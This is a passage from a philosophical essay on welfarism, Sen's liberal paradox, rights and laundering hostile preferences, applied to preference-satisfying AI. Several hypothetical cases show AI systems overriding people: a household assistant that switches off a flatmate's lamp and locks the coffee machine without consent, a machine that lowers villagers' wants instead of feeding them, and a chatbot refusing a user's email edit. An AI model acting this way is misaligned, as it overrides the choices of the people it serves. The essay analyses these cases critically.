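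On an objective list theory, the torturer may gain nothing from cruelty, so the welfare profile of z, the torture case, would be (4, 8) instead of (7, 8), and a welfarist could prefer y. But a tax that takes wealth from person 2 and wastes all of it also gives (4, 8). If torturing someone still seems worse than wasting their money, a better account of the torturer's welfare doesn't remove the problem.

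### Ng's defence

Ng (1981) replied to Sen directly in *Welfarism*. Ng argues that the ban on torture is a good rule, justified by its long-run effects. Tolerating torture would change people's attitudes, damage social harmony, and eventually reduce everyone's welfare. Ng treats measures like income equality similarly, as stand-ins that governments use when they can't observe welfare well.

Ng's 1990 paper adds that the utility numbers must already include any such effects. If torture makes the sadist crueller and the victim permanently afraid, then the utilities in z are perhaps (6, 3) rather than (7, 8). People who say that z is worse may be thinking of (6, 3) without noticing. Ng also suggests that the feeling that z is worse would persist after we corrected for this, because people come to value a rule for its own sake after first adopting it for its benefits.

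This weakens Sen's example as evidence, because we would probably recoil from z even if welfare were all that mattered. The example is still some evidence, though. Ng insists that basic moral principles must hold in every conceivable case, so he can't dismiss it as far-fetched. If the utilities really are (7, 8) in both outcomes with every effect included, Ng has to say that the two are equally good. That position is consistent, but Sen expected people to reject it.

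Ng then gives four reasons to think that no right is independent of welfare:

- If you keep asking why a right matters, most people eventually give an answer about welfare.
- Rights conflict. A radio station in Melbourne sacked a broadcaster for racist remarks, and Ng thinks only the damage to welfare can tell us consistently how much racism free speech should protect.
- Animals have a right not to suffer kicks, but chairs don't, and the reason is that kicking hurts animals.
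- Suppose the Devil offers every person on earth ten more years of life in return for becoming sterile. If everyone accepts, humanity will be extinct in about a century. Anyone who would suspend freedom of contract to prevent this can't regard it as a basic principle.

I don't think these arguments establish as much as Ng wants. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and "because they are her letters" is no stranger a place to stop than "because it makes her happy". Conflicts between rights require some way of weighing them, but a fixed penalty for each kind of violation would be as consistent as a calculation of welfare. The case of the Devil shows that freedom of contract isn't absolute. Ng goes further and argues that if a right gives way to avoid a disaster, it was never independent of welfare. But a right can matter in itself and still be outweighed, just as a large enough gain for the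 readers outweighs the privacy penalty of 5.

The chair example resembles Ng's main argument for welfarism. Ng first claims that nothing would matter in a world without beings capable of happiness or misery. He infers that in a world with such beings, things matter ultimately only through their effects on how those beings feel. The first claim is very plausible, but it makes the capacity for happiness only a condition for anything to matter, while the conclusion treats happiness as the measure of how much things matter. Sen and Williams's distinction applies here too. Perhaps only a creature that can suffer has rights, but it doesn't follow that violating those rights is bad only to the extent that the creature suffers.

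Even if Ng is right, his defence is of limited help to someone designing a machine to satisfy preferences. When preferences and happiness conflict, he would in principle follow happiness, and he accepts preferences mainly because overriding them tends to do harm.

### What a machine with perfect data would miss

Suppose a machine has exact figures for how much utility every person would have in every possible future, and ranks the futures by utility profiles alone. It can't rank y above z. It may have detailed records of the meals and the torture, and may even have used them to predict the utilities, but its ranking depends only on two numbers that are the same in both cases.

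The machine also can't distinguish a village where people are satisfied because they have enough from one where they are satisfied because they expect nothing, if their utilities are equal. This could affect what the machine does. If its objective counts the preferences people end up with, teaching the villagers to want less can score as well as feeding them, and might take fewer resources. Counting the preferences they have now would help, since few people want a machine to persuade them to want less, but it wouldn't help villagers who had given up hope before the machine arrived.

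In a real population, other people's moral views would often separate the two outcomes, but the ranking would then depend on how strongly people happened to object. If a third person hates torture, the profiles might be (7, 8, 6) for y and (7, 8, 5) for z, so y has the higher total, 21 to 20. The totals would be equal again if the sadist enjoyed the torture one unit more, or if the third person grew used to torture and stopped minding.

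Sumner's reply suggests giving the machine numbers that better measure how well people's lives are really going. That would help the labourer and the disabled person, but only if the designer is willing to overrule what they say they want. It would not help the woman with the private income who earns less than the men. For her complaint to count in its own right, the machine's ranking would have to depend on what work she does and what her employer pays other people for it, whether or not the difference changes anyone's welfare.

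## The conflict between unanimity and personal liberty

Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that the Pareto principle, which many critics of welfarism accept, conflicts with letting each person decide even one private matter, such as the colour of their walls. If you prefer pink walls to white and nothing else changes, society should let you have pink ones, even if most people would rather see white.

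### The theorem and the book

Consider a procedure that takes everyone's rankings of the outcomes and works out which outcomes are better than which. Sen's conditions are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works whatever people prefer.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then x is better than y.
- **Minimal liberty:** at least two people each have a pair of outcomes that they decide. Whichever of the two they prefer is the better one.

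Sen proved that no procedure can meet all these conditions and always leave a best outcome, meaning one that no available alternative beats.

His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Prude and Lewd. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes as follows:

- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
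- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

Prude hates the book but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to.

1. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in whether Prude reads, so Prude decides between them. Nobody reading is therefore better than Prude reading.
2. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in whether Lewd reads, so Lewd decides. Lewd reading is therefore better than nobody reading.
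3. Both of them prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading. By the Pareto principle, Prude reading is better than Lewd reading.

Every outcome is now worse than one of the others, so there is no best one.

Geist's 2009 talk *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, named after Sen's paper, divides the general proof into three cases. If two people decide the same pair of outcomes, their rights conflict when they disagree about it. If their pairs share one outcome, relabelling the outcomes gives the example of the book. If their pairs share none, one person decides between x and y, and the other between z and w. Suppose the first ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's right puts x above y, and the second's puts z above w. Both prefer y to z and w to x, so x beats y, y beats z, z beats w and w beats x. The same cycle arises in a larger society if everyone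 else also prefers y to z and w to x.

The proof doesn't assume that the ranking is transitive, and it doesn't need the independence condition from the welfarism theorem. Geist mentions one apparent escape, which is to apply the conditions only to choices between two options. A procedure can then respect them in every such choice and still have Prude read when all three options are available, so Prude's right disappears as soon as a third option is added. The impossibility returns if we forbid choosing an option when another available option beats it.

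A machine that ranks outcomes by utility profiles can easily pick one, because its ranking doesn't depend on whose reading is at stake. Suppose each person's utilities are 3, 2 and 1 for their best, middle and worst outcomes. With Prude's utility first, the profiles are (3, 1) if nobody reads, (2, 3) if Prude reads and (1, 2) if Lewd reads. Adding utilities, multiplying them, maximising the worst-off person's utility and using the Borda count all favour making Prude read. If Prude's aversion were strong enough, adding would favour nobody reading. But no rule that satisfies the Pareto principle can choose Lewd reading, which is what happens if each of them decides about their own reading.

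*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that Prude's and Lewd's private spheres aren't independent in this example, since at most one of them can read the single copy. But a second copy doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose both reading is Lewd's favourite outcome and Prude's least favourite, with their rankings otherwise unchanged. Prude prefers not to read, whatever Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read, whatever Prude does. So only Lewd reads, although both would rather that only Prude did. Mapping Ignorance, a science blog, reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when people understand the same outcomes differently.

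### Mishra's two annotators

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, made an early attempt to apply Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two annotators, A and B, compare three outputs about a political party:

1. The party is fascist.
2. The party is not fascist.
3. The party has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

A strongly opposes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political bias, so A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2. B doesn't mind taking a side and ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values let B decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3, and that the result is inconsistent with the Pareto principle.

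The example does not produce a cycle. Only annotator B has rights, and B's choices put 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, which is simply B's own ranking. That ranking also respects the one preference the annotators share, that 3 is better than 1. The example can be repaired without changing either annotator's preferences if A decides between 1 and 2, and B decides only between 2 and 3. Then 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1 because both annotators prefer it.

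But it is unclear why A should get to decide whether a chatbot calls a party fascist. Lewd's reading a book mainly affects Lewd, whereas an annotator's comparison helps determine what strangers will read, and the annotator may never use the model. A has a private interest in not revealing a political bias, but a developer can protect that interest by keeping the ratings anonymous, whatever the model writes.

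Mishra's other example is closer to a private matter. A student using a chatbot in class would rather not encounter language they consider racist. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) offers a still clearer case, in which you ask an AI to gender an email draft and it refuses because its alignment forbids this. Other people's values then govern how you write your own email. If this is coercion, it comes primarily from whoever set the constraints, acting through the AI.

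In both cases, the private matter belongs to a user and is unrelated to which annotator said what. A developer could avoid many such conflicts by letting the model treat each user differently. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that adapt a shared model to an individual using a few comparisons, though they warn that this may narrow what people read. But users can also care about how the model treats other people, as Prude cares about what Lewd reads, so personalization doesn't rule out the paradox.

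Mishra also concludes that any AI system trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect, which is too strong. Sen proved that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict, but many combinations don't. If Prude and Lewd cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book and neither would object.

Alignment researchers have since worked much harder on unanimity than on liberty. Halpern and colleagues treat unanimity as a minimum standard for reward models, and their survey includes no condition that protects private choices. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) look for richer reward models or better-designed comparison data that would restore unanimity where training breaks it. The voters in their model are principles such as helpfulness and non-toxicity. A response that is more helpful and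 less toxic than another should surely score higher, and Sen's theorem is no objection to this, because principles have no private choices to protect. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses liberty and describes it as underexplored, but focuses mainly on when an AI may resist a user's wishes for the sake of the user's own long-term flourishing. Sen's problem is different, because it arises even when the AI makes no judgment of its own about what is good for anyone.

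### An assistant in a shared flat

Suppose Mara and Joel share a flat, and an AI assistant runs the lights, the kitchen and their calendars. Mara likes to read in bed until two in the morning. Joel likes to skip breakfast. Each gets 1 unit of utility from keeping their own habit, but 2 units if the other gives theirs up. With Mara's utility first, the possibilities are:

| | Joel skips breakfast | Joel eats breakfast |
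|---|---|---|
| **Mara reads until two** | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| **Mara stops at eleven** | (0, 3) | (2, 2) |

Whatever the other does, Mara does better by reading until two and Joel does better by skipping breakfast. If each decides for themselves, they end up at (1, 1), although both would prefer (2, 2). Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, notes that Sen's paradox resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off.

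Mara's bedtime and Joel's breakfast are private matters, unlike a chatbot's description of a political party. An assistant that adds up utilities will favour the outcome in which both of them change, since its total is 4 and every other outcome gives 2 or 3. Multiplying utilities or favouring the worst-off person leads to the same result. If the assistant is uncertain about their preferences, it may ask first. If it is confident, it can switch off Mara's lamp at eleven and lock the coffee machine until Joel has eaten, without the agreement of either, though both prefer the result to their present life.

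### Waiving and trading rights

The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in 1974 that people may bargain their rights away. As Suzumura sets out Gibbard's rule, you normally have the right to reject y in favour of x when the difference between them is your own affair. You lose that right if insisting on x could lead to an outcome you like no better than y, through other people's rights and changes that everyone prefers. Gibbard proved that rights of this kind are always compatible with the Pareto principle. In the example of the book, if Prude refuses to read it, Lewd will read it instead, which Prude likes even less. Geist observes that Prude does better by waiving the right.

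The rule also allows the change at the flat. If Mara insists on reading until two while Joel eats breakfast, Joel can go back to skipping it, and she falls from 2 to 1. Her right to reject the new arrangement lapses, and so does Joel's.

Under this rule, however, Mara's waiver follows from her preferences, so nobody has to ask her. An assistant that applied the rule to its own predictions would switch off her lamp, as the utility-maximising assistant would. If Mara has to give the waiver herself, the assistant should offer the trade to both of them and do nothing unless both accept.

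Suppose they do accept, and at eleven on the first night Mara wants to finish her chapter. She would still gain by breaking the deal as long as Joel kept his side. If the assistant lets her, Joel will probably stop eating breakfast, and they will be back at (1, 1). If it enforces the deal, it has to switch off her lamp against her present wishes and monitor what Joel eats. Someone who believes in freedom of contract can accept this, perhaps with a limit on how long the deal lasts. But Mara might reasonably think she has given up more privacy than she meant to.

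The exact terms of Gibbard's rule matter. Under it, a right lapses even if insisting on it would leave the person no worse off than waiving it. The economist Jerry Kelly thought this too cautious and proposed that a right lapse only if insisting on it could leave the person worse off. Under a further revision, whether a right lapses also depends on whether later moves could repair the damage. Suzumura proved that no procedure can satisfy either revision for every possible set of preferences, even if it doesn't have to satisfy the Pareto principle.

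Suzumura also found that rights and the Pareto principle are compatible if concern for the worst-off can restrict how people use their rights. In a simple version of this idea, Mara couldn't go back to late reading while Joel was eating breakfast, because that would change their utilities from (2, 2) to (3, 0). Her freedom would then depend on how low Joel's utility was, much as the worst-off rule protected the letters only when their owner was badly off.

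Letting people trade their rights makes those rights compatible with the Pareto principle, but not with formal welfarism. Suppose Joel stops caring when Mara goes to bed, while her utility still rises by 2 if he eats breakfast. He has nothing to gain from a deal, so he can skip breakfast, although eating it would lower his utility by only 1. A dispute over where to put a shared bookcase could have the same utilities, but neither person has a special claim to decide that, so the assistant could reasonably side with Mara because she gains more than Joel loses. A formally welfarist rule has to treat the two disputes alike, as it did the letters and the garden bench.

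### Rights as moves in a game

Sen's condition defines a right by a person's preferences between complete outcomes. Robert Nozick suggested instead in 1974 that exercising a right fixes some feature of the world, and that any social choice has to be made among the options that remain. Suzumura traces a series of game-theoretic accounts of rights to this suggestion, including the one in *Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992).

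Their main example has a conformist and a non-conformist who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants their shirts to match, the non-conformist wants them to differ, and neither knows what the other prefers or will choose. From best to worst, with the conformist's shirt first, they rank the outcomes as follows:

- Conformist: white–white, blue–blue, blue–white, white–blue.
- Non-conformist: blue–white, white–blue, white–white, blue–blue.

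Suppose both are cautious and choose the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad. The conformist avoids white, which could lead to white–blue, and the non-conformist avoids blue, which could lead to blue–blue, so the outcome is blue–white. But the conformist prefers white–white, which differs only in the colour of the conformist's own shirt. If Sen's condition covers this pair, the outcome violates the conformist's right, even though both people chose their own shirts.

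If each person's preference decides between any two outcomes that differ only in their own shirt, all four outcomes violate somebody's right, even without the Pareto principle. Gaertner and colleagues conclude that the right to choose your shirt is the freedom to put on either one. They describe rights with a game form, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not people's preferences.

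An assistant that follows this account leaves the lamp to Mara and breakfast to Joel, however confident it is about what they would prefer. It can respect their rights without knowing their preferences. The account also explains what someone loses when they are given vegetarian food without a choice, even if they would always have chosen it. Sen had acknowledged this loss, but his condition leaves it out.

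If reading late and skipping breakfast are the only moves that matter, Mara and Joel will still end up at (1, 1). They could reach (2, 2) if the game also let them sign a binding agreement. The designer has to decide whether to allow such agreements and which actions belong to whom, and a game form can't settle either question.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) finds that more freedom can go with higher welfare, but its result doesn't resolve the conflict in Mara and Joel's case. It measures a person's freedom by the menu of outcomes a mechanism lets them choose from, and considers mechanisms in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Replacing one such mechanism with another can't make anyone worse off if each person's new menu contains their old one. If the assistant always imposes the change, Mara's menu contains only (2, 2). If she and Joel decide for themselves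 and he skips breakfast, she can choose between (1, 1) and (0, 3), so neither menu contains the other.

On this view, welfarism can still be held as a claim about which outcomes are better. The assistant may rank (2, 2) above (1, 1), as long as it gives up consequentialism and still leaves Mara's lamp alone.

### Giving up the Pareto principle

Sen blamed the conflict on the Pareto principle, or at least on applying it mechanically without asking why people have their preferences. In a 1976 paper that Suzumura reconstructs, Sen distinguishes having a preference from wanting it to count in a collective decision. Prude might prefer to read the book rather than let Lewd read it, and still accept that Lewd should decide whether he reads it.

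Sen calls a person liberal if they want their own preferences to count only when these fit with each person's preferences about their own private matters. In the book case, the private choices together rank Lewd reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above Prude reading. A liberal would therefore not want their preference for Prude reading over Lewd reading to count. Unanimity requires everyone's preferences to count, so one liberal is enough to remove the conflict, provided that people's rights don't already clash, as they do in the shirt example.

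If Mara is liberal, the assistant will stop counting her wish that Joel would eat breakfast, and it will leave their habits alone. She doesn't have to work out which wishes to withdraw. Suzumura imagines a well-informed umpire who works this out for "passive" liberals, and a household assistant could do the same. But if both flatmates insist that their wishes about each other should count, the conflict remains. They may also have good reasons to insist, beyond mere nosiness. Geist suggests that Prude may be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading the book.

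Formal welfarism rules out ranking Lewd reading the book above Prude reading it when both people prefer the reverse, at least if the utilities represent their overall preferences. Substantive welfarism may allow that ranking, depending on how the book would affect each person's welfare. If Prude would be miserable reading it and Lewd would enjoy it, a welfarist has good reason to agree with Sen.

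Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, makes this connection precise. Sen's condition requires only that people decide one pair of outcomes each. Mori's condition, called individual sovereignty, makes society follow a person's preference whenever only that person's own outcome is at stake, including when there is risk. It doesn't assume the Pareto principle. If each person's utility is one part that depends on their own outcome plus another that depends on everyone else's, society's utility must be

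W = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, with every weight a_j greater than zero.

Here s_j is the part of person j's utility that comes from their own outcome. Suppose two lotteries give Mara the same chances and everyone else the same chances, and differ only in how her outcome is correlated with theirs. Mara is indifferent between them, so society must be too. The same holds for every other person, so W must be a sum of separate parts, one for each person. Person j's part must rank lotteries over j's outcomes as j does, so it must be a positive multiple of s_j plus a constant.

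At the flat, s_j is 1 for keeping a habit and 0 for giving it up. Whatever the weights, W is therefore highest when Mara reads and Joel skips breakfast, so the assistant leaves them alone. This guarantees liberty much more strongly than Sen's condition does, yet it leads back to adding up utilities. If s_j measures how well person j's life goes, the result is welfarist. Only the Pareto principle for overall preferences has to be given up. Mori contrasts this with a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio, who keep the Pareto principle and find that people's preferences about one another then determine almost everything.

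*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses a weaker liberty condition, which lets a person decide between options only when the choice leaves everyone else's utility unchanged. This condition is compatible with a version of the Pareto principle. But it doesn't protect Mara's choice of bedtime, because Joel minds when she goes to bed, and it fails to protect Lewd for the same reason.

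Sovereignty still protects Mara when Joel minds, but it requires that her outcome can change while his stays the same. The private letters don't meet this condition, because opening them changes the readers' outcomes as well as the owner's. Mori extends the theorem to cases where some combinations of outcomes are impossible, and finds that the strength of sovereignty depends on which combinations remain. An assistant that maximised W could let Mara read as late as she liked and still open somebody's letters if enough people wanted to know what was in them.

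## Discounting hostile and meddling preferences

If a machine adds up everyone's preferences, the cruel and nosy ones count along with the rest. A designer could exclude those preferences and still add up the others. Philosophers and economists were arguing about such filters decades before Russell proposed his machine.

Russell's machine needs to discount hostile preferences, because it would otherwise serve a sadist as diligently as anyone else. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a Harriet who actively prefers that other people suffer. Her robot, Robbie, would look for undetectable ways to hurt them and would then have to tell her, since she can't enjoy suffering she doesn't know about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that expected utility theory sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable, so a sadist with consistent preferences has as valid a utility function as anyone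 else.

### What the filters leave out

In the paper that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi filters preferences twice. He first replaces the preferences people show in their behaviour with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. This removes mistakes, but a calm and well-informed person can still be cruel, so he also excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He writes that a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

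Dworkin's filter removes far more than Harsanyi's. It keeps personal preferences, which are about what the person holding them does or gets, and drops all external ones. BLTC Research's *Preference* traces this to a right to equal consideration when a society assigns goods and opportunities, a right that double counting would violate. If Prude wants Lewd not to read the novel out of a sincere belief that Lewd would be better off without it, Harsanyi's filter would keep that wish because it isn't malicious. Dworkin's would drop it, and the liberal paradox would disappear too, since only Lewd's own wishes about his reading would count.

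Cleaning up preferences before counting them is often called laundering, after a chapter title in Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. One kind that Chang lists, personal preferences that rest on external ones, is especially hard to launder. Dworkin's example was a white law student who wants white classmates. The wish looks personal because it is about the student's own surroundings, but the student has it only because of a view about who belongs at law school. Dworkin doubted that any legislature could separate the two kinds of preference, and thought that people needed rights partly for this reason. A machine might do better than a legislature, but it would need detailed information about each voter's motives.

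Russell, following Harsanyi, thinks designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" against negative altruism, his term for a preference that other people have lower welfare. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he told Quanta Magazine that his gut feeling was that programmers could successfully give harmful preferences less weight. Two years later, in *If We Succeed*, he still listed the preferences of evil individuals among the open research problems.

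### The arena and the tunnel

The arithmetic by which 1,001 believers outweighed one life also applies to the Roman arena that Tasioulas describes. If the victim would lose 1,000 units of utility and each spectator would gain 1, the killing would increase total utility whenever there were more than 1,000 spectators. With a crowd of 50,000, the net gain would be 49,000 units.

If the spectators' pleasure is malicious, Harsanyi's filter sets every gain to zero, and the killing lowers the total by 1,000 however many people are watching. The weight has to be zero, because with any positive weight a large enough audience would outweigh that loss. If hostile preferences counted at a hundredth of their strength, for example, the killing would raise the total once 100,001 people were watching, which is too many for an arena but not for a broadcast.

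The filter may not exclude every spectator's preferences, though. Negative altruism, in Russell's sense, means getting happiness purely from somebody else's reduced welfare. That describes the spectators who would be disappointed to learn that the victim had secretly escaped, but not those who came for the lions and the noise and would have been just as happy with a convincing fake. If no fake is available, 1,001 people who love a spectacle are enough to have the victim killed.

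The filter gives no protection when nobody takes pleasure in the harm. Suppose a rockfall has trapped a surveyor in a road tunnel, and rescuers need a week to reach him. Blasting the tunnel clear today would kill him but spare 1,001 commuters a week of detours. He would lose 1,000 units, and each commuter would gain 1. The commuters bear him no ill will and would be glad if he survived. Their wish for a shorter drive is neither malicious nor external, so it passes both Harsanyi's filter and Dworkin's, and blasting yields a net gain of 1 unit.

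The surveyor has the same right to life as the victim in the arena. If killing the victim is wrong because it violates that right, the filter gave the correct answer in the arena for a reason that has little to do with the right. Many ordinary violations, like the tunnel, involve no ill will. The four people who want to read the private letters are only curious, and Harriet wanted her anniversary dinner without wishing to spoil the secretary-general's evening. Russell explicitly distinguishes negative altruism from everyday greed, in which someone is content to reduce another person's share to increase their own.

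### When the filter removes too much

One could try to protect more people by widening the filter, and there is something to be said for Dworkin's version. In Russell's model of two people, suppose Alice is completely selfish and Bob cares about her welfare half as much as his own. Their total utility is then

1.5 × w_A + w_B

where w_A and w_B are their own welfare. If each person's welfare is the square root of their income and there are 100 units of income to share, the total is highest when Alice gets about 69 and Bob about 31. Bob gets less than half because he is the nicer of the two. If the machine ignores external preferences, it gives them 50 each.

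Russell accepts that the unequal split may seem grossly unfair, but replies that Bob would be content with it and would resist any attempt to move income back to him. He adds that anyone who finds this unrealistic should imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. That changes the example a good deal, because a machine that split the household's income evenly between a father and his baby, on the grounds that his love for her is an external preference, would ignore most of what he wants from it. Dworkin's filter suits a household robot much less well than the public decisions it was meant for, where a child with a devoted father perhaps shouldn't get more than an orphan.

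The filter also discards people's concern for justice. Suppose a man is in prison for a crime he didn't commit. Release would be worth 1,000 units to him, but his town would have to compensate him, which would cost each of its 1,001 taxpayers 1 unit. Another 100,000 people, who have read about the case and will never meet him, want him freed because he is innocent, and each would gain 0.1 units. If everyone's preferences count, release has a net benefit of 1,000 + 10,000 − 1,001 = 9,999 units. But the readers' preferences are external, while the taxpayers' wish to keep their money is personal. Dworkin's filter therefore removes only the readers' 10,000 units, and the man stays in prison because release now has a net loss of 1 unit.

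### Deciding which preferences are hostile

Harsanyi's narrower filter would keep the readers' preferences, but someone has to decide what belongs on his list. Sen and Williams consider a purely formal test, which would exclude any preference that refers negatively to other people's preferences. That test would also exclude a great many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They conclude that Harsanyi's exclusion rests on a moral judgement. Harsanyi seems to have known that he lacked a test. In a footnote, he praises the German philosopher Leonard Nelson for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate interests, regrets that Nelson gave no clear criterion, and leaves the problem for another occasion.

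Resentment is the most doubtful item on the list. A woman who earns less than men for the same work may well resent it, and so may a slave who watches the owner eat. Their resentment expresses a complaint that somebody ought to answer. A machine that discarded it as antisocial would favor the employer and the slave owner. To avoid this, the machine would have to distinguish justified resentment from unjustified, which requires judgments about fair pay and slavery that don't come from adding up preferences.

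Sen and Williams also show how the filter could exclude most critics of utilitarianism. Harsanyi holds that moral preferences, by definition, give equal weight to everyone's interests. If people who believe in rights are confused about what morality is, and the machine excludes preferences that come from confusion, then it will exclude their belief in rights. Harsanyi doesn't draw this conclusion, but his theory doesn't seem to prevent it.

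Removing preferences also causes a mathematical problem. Utilities are calculated from a person's choices between lotteries, which reflect all of that person's preferences at once. Sen and Williams note that it is difficult to keep the scale consistent after some preferences are removed. Suppose a spectator's best outcome is watching an execution, the worst is going hungry, and a good dinner for certain is exactly as attractive as an even chance of the other two. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dinner is worth 0.5 to the spectator. For a neighbour with no taste for executions, the dinner is the best outcome and is worth 1.

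Now the filter removes the execution. If the spectator's dinner stays at 0.5, the machine will treat the spectator's hunger as half as important as the neighbour's because of a cruel wish it is supposed to ignore. If the machine stretches the scale so that the dinner is worth 1, everything else the spectator wants counts twice as much as before. A measure of how hungry each of them is would settle the matter, but that measure wouldn't come from their choices.

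It is also hard to find the hostile part of a preference in the first place. Russell argues that envy and pride are far more common than sadism and have much the same effect in the mathematics. He tells a story he heard from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood, and said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost a wife and all his children. In Russell's formula, Alice's utility is

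U_A = (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C − E − P) × w_B

where C is how much she cares about Bob, E is her envy and P is her pride in being better off. If C is 0.5 and E and P add up to 0.25, her utility is 1.25 × w_A + 0.25 × w_B. Another Alice, who feels no envy or pride and cares about Bob at 0.2, has a utility of w_A + 0.2 × w_B. Multiplying this by 1.25 gives the envious Alice's utility exactly, so the two would make the same choice in every situation. Yet the filter should raise the envious Alice's concern for Bob to 0.5 and leave the other's at 0.2. Behaviour alone can't tell the machine which Alice it is serving. Russell also worries that pride may be essential to self-esteem, in which case removing it could do harm.

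Developers could apply a related filter to training data. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that could select for spite, to stop an AI from becoming spiteful itself. This is easier in one respect than discounting hostile preferences, because a developer can discard a doubtful comparison without deciding how much the annotator's other wishes should count.

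### A right to life against a religious belief

Some people would kill without hostility. A believer might think God requires a stranger's death and even pray for the stranger's soul. Russell covers this case in his remark to Gardels that your right to life wins every time and so puts an upper bound on the weight of such a belief.

Limiting each believer to 1 unit doesn't always protect the right, since 1,001 believers would still outweigh your loss of 1,000. To protect you against eight billion believers, the limit would have to be less than one eight-millionth of a unit each. Religious belief would then count for almost nothing in every other decision, including how to bury the dead or which days to keep free from work. A designer could apply the limit only when somebody's life is at stake, but would then already be using the right to life to decide when the limit applies.

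One argument for justifying the limit by welfare alone is that the killing doesn't improve the believers' own lives, since their wish concerns what happens to someone else. This works if they will never think about the matter again, but not if they are terrified of damnation, because the terror lowers their welfare whatever its cause.

People's own choices are evidence against another argument, that death is so great a loss that no number of smaller losses can add up to it. Suppose you accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to drive to a party that is worth 0.001 units to you. If you are choosing consistently, your death can't be a loss of more than 1,000 units. If it were an infinite loss, you would never take such a risk for any ordinary benefit, but almost everyone does.

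Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, distinguishes two ways of defending people against censorship. The goal-based defence is that censorship would leave the community worse off in the long run, and the rights-based defence is that it would be wrong even if it left the community better off, even in the long run. A welfarist can offer a goal-based defence of the right to life, since people who needn't fear their neighbours' religion will live better. But "every time" is what someone with the rights-based view would say.

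### Goodwill as the reason preferences count

Harsanyi has a good answer to the complaint that his filter brings in a moral judgement from outside. He holds that our moral commitments to other people, including our reason to count their preferences, come from a general goodwill and sympathy towards them. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of malice, so on this view the reason for counting ordinary preferences is also the reason for ignoring malicious ones. For example, if an elder child enjoys tormenting a younger one, a loving parent gives that enjoyment no weight at all, rather than weighing it against the younger child's distress.

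Not every utilitarian agrees. Harsanyi cites J. J. C. Smart, who imagined a universe with a single inhabitant, a sadist who wrongly believes that other people are being tortured and is delighted by the thought. Smart judged this universe better than one whose inhabitant had the same belief and grieved. Nobody is hurt in either universe, and the sadist is at least happy. If Smart is right, a sadist's pleasure is good for the sadist, and real sadism is bad because of the victim's pain. A filter that ignores the pleasure would then leave out some welfare, which a strict welfarist can't accept.

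Filtering out hostile and meddling preferences means giving up formal welfarism, because the ranking then depends on what people's preferences are about. With the filter, the machine can rank redistribution above torture in Sen's example. But, as with a better theory of the torturer's welfare, it still ranks the torture level with a wasteful tax that harms the victim as much, because the filter excludes the torturer's pleasure without adding any reason against torture beyond the harm it does.

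Appealing to goodwill doesn't protect the surveyor in the tunnel either. Someone who wishes the commuters well wants them to have a shorter drive, so the convenience of all 1,001 commuters belongs in the sum. Most people of goodwill would still refuse to set off the explosives. If they are right, either summing is the wrong way to combine the commuters' gains with the surveyor's loss, or his life should not be weighed against their convenience at all.

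## Justifying rights as rules that serve welfare

A welfarist can refuse to blast the tunnel without giving the surveyor's life any weight beyond his own loss of 1,000 units. Suppose motorists learned that rescuers kill trapped drivers whenever a detour annoys enough people. If a million motorists each lost 0.01 units of welfare to worry, the total loss would be 10,000 units, while the blast's net gain is only 1. A rule against killing people for the convenience of others would therefore raise total welfare, and the surveyor's right to life could be the protection this rule gives him.

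On the two-level view, people should follow firm moral rules that are chosen for their effects on welfare. A welfarist who holds this view can agree with Ng that rights are only means to welfare, but still deny that people should decide case by case whether to respect them. The rules also protect people from those who bear them no ill will, which a filter on hostile preferences does not do.

### Why a utilitarian would want rules

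Critics of utilitarianism have long complained that there is no time to calculate the effects of an act before doing it. John Stuart Mill replied in the nineteenth century that ordinary moral rules record what humanity has learned, over its whole past, about what acts tend to lead to. In a passage that Russell quotes, Mill compares these rules to the Nautical Almanac, which sailors take to sea because they have no time to do the astronomical calculations on board. Mill called such rules secondary principles and thought we should appeal directly to welfare only when they conflict. The rules that protect rights are especially firm because they give people security, which Mill thought nobody could do without, since few things are worth having if anyone stronger can take them away a moment later.

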